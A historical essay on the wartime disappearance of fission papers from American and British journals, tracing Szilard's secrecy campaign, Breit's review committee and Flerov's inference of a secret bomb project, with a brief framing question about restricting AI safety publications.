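# The disappearance of fission papers from journals as a signal of secret Allied work

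## What physicists knew about fission when the war began

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, usually after a neutron strikes it. Two German chemists discovered it at the end of 1938, and for about a year and a half physicists in many countries published their findings freely. Then fission papers almost disappeared from American and British journals, because scientists there had begun to withhold them while their governments looked into an atomic bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed the gap. He concluded that a secret bomb project explained it and wrote to Stalin's government to say so. Whether his conclusion was justified depends on what a well-informed reader could expect to find in the journals, which in turn depends on the physics of the time and how physicists shared news.

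### Fission and the chain reaction

In Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result in a letter to the British weekly *Nature*, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939). They noted that physicists had considered before that uranium might turn into much lighter elements, but had always rejected the idea. Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron adds enough energy to stretch the drop, and the electrical repulsion between its two ends then tears it apart. According to *Nuclear Fission* by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), the pair put the energy of one split at about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical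 reactions involve only a few electron volts.

Physicists already knew of nuclear reactions that released energy, but they could not use them because firing particles at the target took far more energy than the reactions gave back. Fission offered a way around this because it releases neutrons as well as energy, and each neutron can split another nucleus. If enough of them do, the process sustains itself, which is called a chain reaction.

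Whether a chain reaction can happen depends on ν, the number of neutrons released per fission, and p, the chance that a given neutron splits another nucleus. The reaction keeps going if ν × p is at least 1. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, which is about the true figure, at least four neutrons in ten must split another nucleus. With one neutron per fission, every neutron would have to, and since some are always lost, no chain reaction could run. When ν × p is well above 1, the reaction grows explosively. If each fission causes two more, about eighty rounds are enough to split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. Teams in Paris and New York therefore hurried to measure ν, and Badash and colleagues report that the teams arrived at values of 2 and 3.5 in March and April 1939. Either value was high enough to allow a chain reaction.

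Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of August 1945, sets out the problem of achieving a chain reaction as it looked in 1940. Its second chapter, online as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, describes four competing outcomes for a neutron: it can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by an impurity, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, or cause a fission. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because they escape through the surface but cause fission throughout the volume, and volume grows faster than surface area. At the critical size, neutron production just balances losses. Purer materials reduce absorption by impurities.

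Absorption by uranium itself is harder to deal with. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but different weights. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but not uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of intermediate speed. Fission releases fast neutrons, so as they slow down they pass through the range of speeds at which uranium-238 is likely to absorb them.

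One remedy is a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down. If lumps of uranium are set in a moderator, the neutrons slow down between the lumps, where uranium-238 cannot absorb them. This arrangement, called a reactor, can produce steady power from ordinary uranium. It cannot serve as a bomb, because a bomb's reaction must build up before the material blows itself apart. That requires fast neutrons and uranium-235 that has been separated from the uranium-238. Separation was daunting because the two isotopes are chemically identical, and by 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale.

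Plutonium offered a way to make a bomb without separating uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays in two steps into element 94, later named plutonium. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this element would split as uranium-235 does. Because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from spent uranium with ordinary chemistry, so anyone with a working reactor also has a source of bomb material. In 1940 this was still a prediction, and physicists discussed part of it only in private.

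Smyth lists eleven findings about fission that were "generally known in June 1940, both here and abroad", including which isotope slow neutrons split, how much energy fission releases, and that each fission yields between one and three neutrons. He judged in hindsight that everything needed for a serious attempt at a bomb was available that year. But physicists lacked the numbers needed to determine whether a bomb was practical. Guesses at the critical size of a uranium-235 bomb ranged from one kilogram to a hundred, and equally able physicists made contradictory predictions. Anyone who followed the literature in 1940 knew that a bomb was conceivable but could not learn from it whether one would work.

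### The journals as a news channel

Physicists of the 1930s learned of each other's results mainly from journals, and above all from short letters that editors printed fast. The first papers on fission appeared within weeks of each other. Hahn and Strassmann's paper came out in Germany on 6 January 1939. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, brought the news to the United States on 16 January and discussed it at a conference in Washington ten days later. Several laboratories began experiments before the meeting was over, and the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, carried confirmations from four of them in its issue of 15 February. The Paris group had already published on 30 January, and Frisch's experimental letter, dated 16 January, appeared in *Nature* on 18 February.

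Credit went to whoever published first, so physicists had reason to publish quickly. Bohr had hoped to keep the discovery quiet until Meitner and Frisch had published, but the news got out at Princeton on the day he landed. Competition for credit also gave physicists a reason to check each other's work. Another laboratory would normally confirm an important claim, correct it or publish a better measurement within months.

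Smyth counts nearly a hundred papers on fission by 6 December 1939, when Louis Turner of Princeton finished a review of the field. The bookseller J. F. Ptak (2013) reproduces Turner's 133 references in *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940*. About a hundred of them date from 1939. Of these, about forty are to the *Physical Review* and about twenty-five to *Nature*, so a reader of those two journals alone could follow well over half of the world's work on fission. Most of the rest are to German and French journals. The two journals also carried Soviet work, by Yakov Frenkel of Leningrad in the *Physical Review* and by Vitaly Khlopin of Leningrad's Radium Institute and two co-authors in *Nature*.

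By mid-1940 specialists knew the open questions: how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and whether anyone could separate the isotopes in quantity. In peacetime, an informed reader would have expected several laboratories to report on each of these within a year or so. This rough forecast of how much and what kind of work should appear if nobody is hiding anything is a baseline. An absence of papers is informative only when compared with one.

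*Nuclear Fission* (1940), a review article in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, described a "deluge" of papers before the end of February 1939 and added that the pace had since slowed. The easy experiments had been done, so somewhat fewer papers in 1940 than in 1939 would not have been surprising even without secrecy.

### Soviet work to June 1941

Soviet physicists both read and contributed to the journals that carried fission research. The centre of their nuclear research was the Physico-Technical Institute in Leningrad, where Igor Kurchatov had led a nuclear department since 1933. According to Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the institute's part in the Soviet atomic project, the physicists learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939. Petrzhak and Flerov (1961) recalled in *Spontaneous Fission of Nuclei* that Kurchatov's seminar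 on neutron physics covered practically all the important work done at home or abroad.

Two physicists at a neighbouring institute, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, developed the theory of the chain reaction. Khariton ran an explosives laboratory, and Zeldovich worked on the theory of gunpowder, among other things. They did their uranium calculations in the evenings, outside their official plan. In three papers in the main Soviet physics journal in 1939 and 1940, they worked out the conditions under which a chain reaction can start and recognised that a small share of the neutrons emerges with a delay, which matters for controlling the reaction. *Деление и цепной распад урана*, a survey of fission they published in August 1940, describes the experiments of Meitner, Frisch and the Paris group one after another. They published all this work openly, when American physicists had already started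 to restrict their own publications. The only part that stayed out of print was a section of a 1941 survey containing a sound estimate of the critical mass. It reached the editors that year, but the war intervened and it appeared in 1983.

Modest official interest followed. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, describe the Uranium Commission that the Academy of Sciences set up on 30 July 1940. Khlopin chaired it, and Kurchatov and Khariton were members. Its job was to plan the Academy's uranium research and get methods of isotope separation developed. At a conference in Moscow that November, Kurchatov told his colleagues that a chain reaction was possible in principle, using either ordinary uranium with heavy water or uranium enriched in the 235 isotope with ordinary water. The country did not have nearly enough heavy water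 or enriched uranium for either method.

A few people already wanted a weapon. In October 1940, two physicists in Kharkov described a uranium bomb in *Claim for an Invention from V. Maslov and V. Shpinel* (1940) and asked that the work be secret. Maslov pressed the case the following February in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), relying on recent research that was mostly foreign. Experts were unenthusiastic, and in April 1941 the Radium Institute (1941) told the military that practical use of fission energy was "a more or less distant prospect". The idea of a bomb was therefore in Soviet files well before Flerov wrote about one, but its advocates lacked a reason for the state to treat it as urgent.

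Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the day after builders handed over the building for the institute's new cyclotron, a particle accelerator that was still unfinished. Most of the staff left for Kazan, on the Volga, and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines. Nuclear research practically stopped. Petrzhak later thought that without the war Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. That seems optimistic, since Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago, with far better supplies of graphite and uranium, achieved one only in December 1942, and Dyakov and Gurevich note that finding uranium ore remained an unsolved problem for the Soviets throughout the war.

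### Flerov and spontaneous fission

Flerov was born in Rostov-on-Don in 1913, studied at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute and joined Kurchatov's department. In 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he signed a plan with Kurchatov, Khariton and a fourth physicist for research on using fission energy through a chain reaction. He was already studying one of its questions, whether a large mass of ordinary uranium metal could sustain a reaction with fast neutrons. To test this directly, Kurchatov proposed putting neutron sources inside a massive uranium sphere and observing how fission changed the flow of neutrons. This required a much more sensitive detector than anyone had, so Flerov built one with Konstantin Petrzhak.

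Their paper, available in English as Petrzhak and Flerov (1993), *Spontaneous fission of uranium*, describes a chamber with fifteen plates coated with uranium oxide, which was thirty to forty times as sensitive as the usual kind. Each fission inside it produced an electrical pulse. When the two men removed the neutron source to measure the background, the pulses continued at about six an hour, so either something was wrong with the apparatus or uranium was splitting by itself.

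They spent most of their effort ruling out the first possibility. A chamber without uranium gave no pulses in five hours. Adding a radioactive gas multiplied the small pulses from ordinary radioactive decay but did not raise the count, so those pulses were not combining and being mistaken for fissions. The sizes of the unexplained pulses matched those of fission fragments. To test whether cosmic rays were the cause, the pair took their equipment to a Moscow metro station fifty metres underground. The rays were at least forty times weaker there, but the pulse rate stayed the same.

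This was spontaneous fission, fission without an incoming neutron. Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler had predicted it in the *Physical Review* in 1939, with a half-life for uranium of around 10²² years. Willard Libby had looked for it in California and found nothing. Petrzhak and Flerov estimated a half-life of about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, which made the process hundreds of thousands of times faster than the leading theory of fission predicted. Two of the five references in their paper are to work by themselves and a colleague. The others are to Bohr and Wheeler, to Libby, and to a letter by Frisch in *Nature*.

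They sent the result back along the same route. A short report by Flerov and Petrjak (1940), in the journal's spelling of the second name, appeared in the *Physical Review* that July. Smyth records that three months earlier an American physicist had proposed a committee to control what the country's journals printed. The result was surprising, it concerned the busiest topic in physics, and it appeared in the journal that most specialists read. Other laboratories could test it by building a bigger chamber. Flerov had good reason to expect replies, and looking for them was partly how he noticed how little was appearing on fission at all.

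By then Flerov had joined the volunteers, after the invasion, and the army had sent him to train as an engineer for bombers. How much could he learn in that position from the missing fission papers, and how much of their absence might he have explained in some other way? The same question now arises for AI safety research, which aims to find and prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. If a government banned its publication, would rivals learn as much from the ban as Flerov did from the missing papers?

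## How Western physicists stopped publishing on fission

Fission papers disappeared from Western journals in stages, mostly because physicists chose to withhold them. A first attempt at secrecy, in the spring of 1939, nearly worked before it collapsed. Secrecy began in Britain, France and Germany when war broke out that September, and in the United States in the first half of 1940, while it was still neutral.

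### Szilard's plan

The idea of withholding results came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what Szilard did from private papers and interviews. While living in England, Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they found secrecy in science alien.

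By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, unemployed and spending his time around the physics department of Columbia University, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, newly arrived from Italy. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, recollections he recorded much later, Szilard (1960) says that he asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi that any work on neutrons from fission ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

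On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris. He explained that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps bombs that would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. Physicists might therefore need to stop publishing on the subject. He added that nobody had agreed on anything yet, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy, which unintentionally weakened Szilard's tentative letter. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

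Szilard and Walter Zinn had just shown the same thing in an experiment at Columbia, as had Fermi's group in another. Both teams sent their results to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, met Fermi in Washington and argued for withholding the papers. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay printing.

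Then the three men heard about the French note. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had shown only that fission releases some neutrons, not how many. He also thought silence would give Columbia a bargaining position, since the Americans would know Joliot's results while he would not know theirs, and he would eventually have to agree to stop publishing too. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

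While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and his friends tried to persuade everybody else to join them. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, signed a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted to his friend Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team. It proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, but that editors delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The date on which a journal received a paper would establish who had made a discovery first, so physicists could keep quiet without losing credit. This was an improvement on Szilard's 1935 proposal, which had offered them nothing in return.

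The response was better than one might expect for such an unusual proposal. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that physicists could keep important results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also been studying neutrons from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined, and was particularly useful because nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office. He could put any newcomer who wrote about fission neutrons in touch with the physicists taking part. By early April,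 the main group Szilard still had to persuade was the French.

### Joliot's refusal

The French answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about the work of Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard cabled back that Roberts had found something harmless. The neutrons Roberts detected came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked again whether the French would delay publication. Joliot replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

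Smyth's official account of 1945 attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found that Joliot's team had several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that every laboratory would stick to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They also expected industrial nuclear power long before a bomb, and might have trouble raising money for it if others published first. They doubted, too, that manuscripts could circulate among four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance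 of chain reactions anyway.

Much of this was reasonable at the time. Physicists then imagined a bomb made of many tons of natural uranium, and the French were right that nobody would build one soon. Nobody had yet thought of plutonium or seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235.

Pegram now decided that Columbia should publish, partly because of a misunderstanding, according to Szilard. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew about the Columbia results. Rabi concluded that the news was already out, but Goldhaber had heard about the results from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy. The campaign seems to have delayed publication in the United States by about two weeks. Madeline Mitchell, publications manager at the institute that produced the *Physical Review*, had moved Szilard and Zinn's letter from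 the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the second French paper, with an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time.

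How much blame the paper deserves is debatable. Katja Grace's study of Szilard's efforts was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's summary, *New report*, states that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart more cautiously refers to officially supported research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. His wording fits the Soviet case better, because the Academy set up its Uranium Commission only in July 1940, fifteen months after the paper came out, and the Soviet Union had no weapons programme then.

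### Wartime rules in Europe

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of even remote military interest. Allied and German scientists did not coordinate this, but each country had its own reasons to keep possible military research secret. Scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries went on publishing almost as before.

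Readers noticed the change gradually, because papers already on their way kept arriving. Szilard remembered receiving a reprint from Joliot in late January or early February 1940, on the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium and water. Fermi told him he did not think much of it. Szilard read it closely, made some calculations, and concluded that the mixture came very near to sustaining a reaction. He thought it would probably succeed with graphite in place of water. France had stopped publishing on fission, but Joliot's paper contributed to one by Szilard, the first important American paper that its author withheld.

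### The papers held back in 1940

Szilard worked out the idea in *Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon*. He sent the *Physical Review* a short version on 6 February 1940 and the full paper on 14 February. That same day, Mitchell (1940) confirmed that her office would not send it to the printer until he released it. Tate accepted the paper in early April and asked Szilard to shorten it. The journal then held it unprinted, much as the 1939 scheme had envisaged.

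Szilard also used his paper to press the government to act. President Roosevelt had appointed a committee on uranium in October 1939, chaired by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, and the physicists had heard almost nothing from it since. Szilard took the paper to Albert Einstein, whose letter to Roosevelt had led to the committee. They agreed that Szilard would, in effect, threaten to publish unless the government asked him not to and showed that it was willing to act. Briggs's committee met again in late April, and on 23 May Szilard wrote to Tate that Briggs had asked him to delay. After the war he described the delay as his own request, made before the government paid for any uranium research. Both descriptions are fair, since he had held the paper from the beginning and later obtained official backing.

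The committee did not want to censor anyone. At the April meeting Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the uranium scientists jointly impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had told Briggs that younger physicists needed publications to build a reputation. He proposed supplementing their university salaries as compensation, perhaps from a special fund, but nothing came of it. That month Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which the journal had already set in type.

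In his paper, Szilard calculated in detail the characteristics of a reactor made of uranium and graphite, and concluded that it would probably work. Weart believes that publishing the paper would have strongly encouraged reactor work in several countries. But Szilard's conclusion depended on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which nobody had measured well. A neutron collides with many carbon atoms while it slows down, so even a small chance of absorption at each collision would stop the reaction.

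Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption in the spring of 1940, using graphite that Briggs's committee had paid for. The absorption was extremely small, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilard suggested to Fermi that perhaps they ought not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. On his next visit, Szilard heard that Pegram had asked Fermi to keep the result to himself. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled.

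Weart considers the decision not to publish Anderson and Fermi's carbon measurement the one that might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Soviet, French and British physicists did not at first consider carbon seriously. A short letter from Anderson and Fermi in the *Physical Review* could have corrected all of them. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because that project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

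The third withheld paper came from Louis Turner of Princeton, who had reviewed the published work on fission a few months earlier. In late May he sent Szilard a copy of *Atomic Energy from U238*, in which he argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into the element later named plutonium, and that this element should undergo fission. Turner was thinking about energy and did not realise he was describing the easiest way to make a bomb. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this method. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, which implied that officials were organising something. Officials were doing little, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

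In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that spring that enough uranium-235 could be separated for an explosive, and they did not publish either. Weart lists their result, the carbon measurement, Turner's prediction and the feasibility of a reactor as the main unpublished discoveries of the period. These results made a bomb look practical, whereas the journals had already printed most of the reasons for thinking one conceivable. The division between published and unpublished work was not exact, since Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton in Leningrad were openly publishing the conditions for a chain reaction, even though Weart counts Soviet groups among those that kept the reactor idea to themselves.

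### The neptunium letter and Breit's committee

Up to this point, secrecy in America depended on Szilard and a few others hearing about a paper in time and persuading its author not to publish it. They failed to stop Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced element 93, later called neptunium. The discovery was announced on 8 June 1940, and the full letter appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 June.

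Neptunium was the first and most essential step on Turner's route to plutonium. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who published its discovery in 1940, were working on elements heavier than uranium and, according to Weart, did not connect this with fission. An arrangement that relied on authors to recognise dangerous work could hardly have stopped them. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested that such revealing information had been published, and their protests helped win support for a more systematic arrangement.

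Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published. He had known Szilard and Eugene Wigner for years, and long conversations with them had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He made the proposal at the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, where he had a seat because he had recently joined the Academy. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Perhaps Breit spoke in April and started writing to editors in June, which would fit most of what both accounts describe.

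The Council set up a Reference Committee for all fields of possible military interest, chaired by the mathematician Luther Eisenhart. Its first subcommittee dealt with uranium fission. Breit chaired it, and the other members were Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, Harold Urey and Jesse Beams. In a telephone interview thirty-five years later (Weart, *Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that he had described the subcommittee's subject as the literature on isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. He also remembered "some prejudice" against Szilard, which kept Szilard off the list of people Breit consulted.

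An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually posted copies to the members, collected their opinions and told the editor their decision. The journal printed the paper if they thought it harmless; otherwise it went only to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard and Weisskopf had offered the French similar terms in 1939, but more physicists now accepted them. As German troops chased the remains of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

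No law or government order required any of this. Smyth calls the arrangement purely voluntary and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. Weart writes that physicists ran it with no government participation, which is not quite right, since Briggs was a government official and headed the government's uranium committee. But he was one of several people running the arrangement, and editors could have ignored them all. Secrecy became compulsory later, once the government took an interest in the bomb project, according to a 1952 newspaper article by Fermi that Esposito (2008) quotes in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the Early Britain's Way to Nuclear Energy*. In the same passage, Fermi includes himself among the physicists who had privately agreed to delay publication because they feared helping the Nazis, but he doesn't mention that he had argued hard against the delay.

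### What readers could still see

The *Physical Review* continued to print some fission papers after June 1940. Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak's report of spontaneous fission appeared in July, after Breit had begun writing to editors. In January 1941 the journal printed a paper by four physicists at Westinghouse who had split uranium and thorium with gamma rays. Such papers did not help anyone build a reactor or a bomb.

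After that, censorship was only one reason so little appeared. American physicists were leaving their usual research for radar, explosives and other war work. Smyth notes that this soon reduced the number of papers reaching the committee "practically to the vanishing point". A paper on fission might be missing because Breit's committee had stopped it, because its author knew not to submit it, or because the author was now working on something else. What the missing papers proved depends a great deal on how well a distant reader could tell these reasons apart.

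The American press reported the secrecy openly. A short item in TIME said that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, to keep research of indirect military importance from the enemy, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret. According to the magazine, so little new work was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. The item is undated but is probably from early 1942, because the journal began combining its two monthly issues that January.

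A longer TIME article, *Science Hush-Hushed*, followed on 11 May 1942, according to Summers's *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (1942), which reprints part of it. Some technical journals had lost as much as half their thickness, and TIME expected them to shrink further because much of the research they were printing had been finished a year earlier. Speakers at a meeting of the American Physical Society had read only 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. Nearly three out of four physicists were working on military problems, up from one in four the year before.

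The article also shows how easily even a well-placed observer could misread the situation, since TIME noticed the missing research and the guards but connected neither with a bomb. It told readers that exploration of the atom had stopped, and quoted the Westinghouse physicist Edward Condon as saying that the only cyclotrons still running were making radioactive materials for medicine. A few paragraphs later it mentioned FBI agents loitering around the University of Chicago, where scientists were filing their research in code. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Fermi and Szilard had moved to Chicago early that year to join the new laboratory in charge of research on producing plutonium.

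### The plutonium papers

The most important papers to reach the *Physical Review* after Breit's committee began its work came from Berkeley. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl submitted a letter about bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. This produced neptunium, some of which seemed to decay into element 94. In March, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent a second letter confirming that it did. McMillan and his colleagues let the journal withhold the discovery, nine months after his published letter on element 93 had caused an uproar. If the letters had appeared, readers abroad would have known that Turner's new element existed and that Berkeley could make it.

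The plutonium discovery papers came out in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs the decision from letters in the journal's files. On 5 March, Tate sent Condon, by then president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that physicists had voluntarily withheld during the war, and offered him the chance to stop publication. That is a small number compared with the roughly one hundred papers on fission published in 1939 alone. Even if the list was incomplete, it suggests that most of the papers missing from the journals were never submitted, because physicists had either reported the work in secret or never done it.

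Condon thought that more delay would only harm research. But he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and wanted Tate to check first with Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor was legally obliged to consult anyone. He said he would still seek advice before printing, as a precaution, because of the Espionage Act. Tate may or may not have sought advice before the issue went out. He had already told Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters, and that he thought they contained nothing that Smyth's report had not already indicated.

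Szilard had more trouble publishing his reactor paper. He studied the Army's declassification guide that spring, decided that nothing in the paper needed to be secret, and sent Tate a shortened version. In August he told Tate that the Army had asked him not to publish for the time being. It had mentioned objections from the Patent Office, but Szilard wrote that he did not understand what they meant.

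## What Flerov noticed and what he wrote

Flerov was already pressing for uranium research to resume when he discovered that fission papers had disappeared from foreign journals. In the autumn of 1941 he argued that a bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. The missing papers gave him a new argument, and over the following months he took his case to the government and finally to Stalin. Evidence suggests he wrote at least six letters, some of them lost, although popular accounts usually reduce the campaign to one discovery and one letter.

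### A cadet's proposal

Much of what historians know about these months comes from Flerov, who described them years later. His recollections fill several pages of *JINR Scientists in War*, a lecture from the museum of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, where he later ran a laboratory. He remembered that after the invasion Kurchatov thought nuclear physics was too remote from the war to justify more effort, and that the staff had to consider where else they could be useful. Flerov joined the Leningrad militia in July 1941, and it sent him to the city's air force academy, which was about to move to Yoshkar-Ola, a town north-west of Kazan.

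He spent four months there learning about the Pe-2, a new dive bomber. Its pilots often blacked out as they pulled out of a dive, so the cadets were learning to maintain the automatic equipment that did it for them. Flerov asked for a posting to the front, but the academy turned him down. Whenever his superiors gave him leave, he sat in the unheated reading room of the Optical Institute and worked on chain reaction calculations. He wanted to know whether uranium, which he had studied before the war as a source of energy, could explode.

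Flerov was mainly worried about Germany. He thought at the time that if anyone could build an atomic bomb, it would be the Germans, not the Americans, British or French. Germany had a strong tradition in nuclear physics, plenty of industry, and supplies of uranium and heavy water. When he later found signs of secrecy in American journals, they pointed to a country he had not expected to be ahead.

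Flerov wrote to his old institute, by then in Kazan, that research on uranium had to resume without delay. He told a young colleague, I. S. Panasyuk, that dropping the subject had probably been a mistake, mainly on the part of Abram Ioffe, the institute's director. In November the institute invited him to come and explain himself. The army did not let ordinary soldiers travel alone in wartime, and B. I. Brustin, an officer at the academy, recalled a week of negotiations that ended when he took personal responsibility for the trip. Flerov left with a week's ration certificate and an order sending him to the Academy of Sciences to discuss "the proposal of Cadet Flerov".

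He spoke on 20 December 1941 to a small group of the Academy's leaders, including Ioffe and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. According to JINR's *Georgy Nikolaevich FLEROV*, a biographical page from his own laboratory, the talk was about chain reactions with fast neutrons, the kind a bomb requires. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the physicist Isai Gurevich, who was in the audience, as recalling that the case seemed "very serious and well-grounded" and that work on uranium ought to resume. Flerov remembered that the Academy's leaders also took it seriously, but told him that the research would need far too many people and too much money, and was out of the question during the war.

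Flerov's listeners in Kazan accepted that the physics deserved attention, but he could not give them a reason to devote scarce resources to it while German troops were still deep inside the country.

### The search in two libraries

Flerov first looked for foreign reactions to his work during this visit. He went through English-language physics journals in a scientific library in Kazan and found no mention of spontaneous fission, whose discovery he and Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* in July 1940. He had little time to look and came away with at most a suspicion.

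At the end of 1941 Flerov finished his course, became a technician-lieutenant and joined the 90th Separate Reconnaissance Squadron. The squadron was based first at Luhansk and then at Voronezh, about 450 kilometres south of Moscow. Voronezh's university library had stayed when other institutions left the city. Flerov recalled that it had American physics journals in spite of the war, and that they interested him more than anything else. He hoped to find new papers on fission and some response to his own, but found neither. The latest issues had nothing on fission by British or French physicists, which was understandable in countries at war, but they had nothing by Americans either. He concluded that publication in the field had stopped and, in his words, "sounded the alarm".

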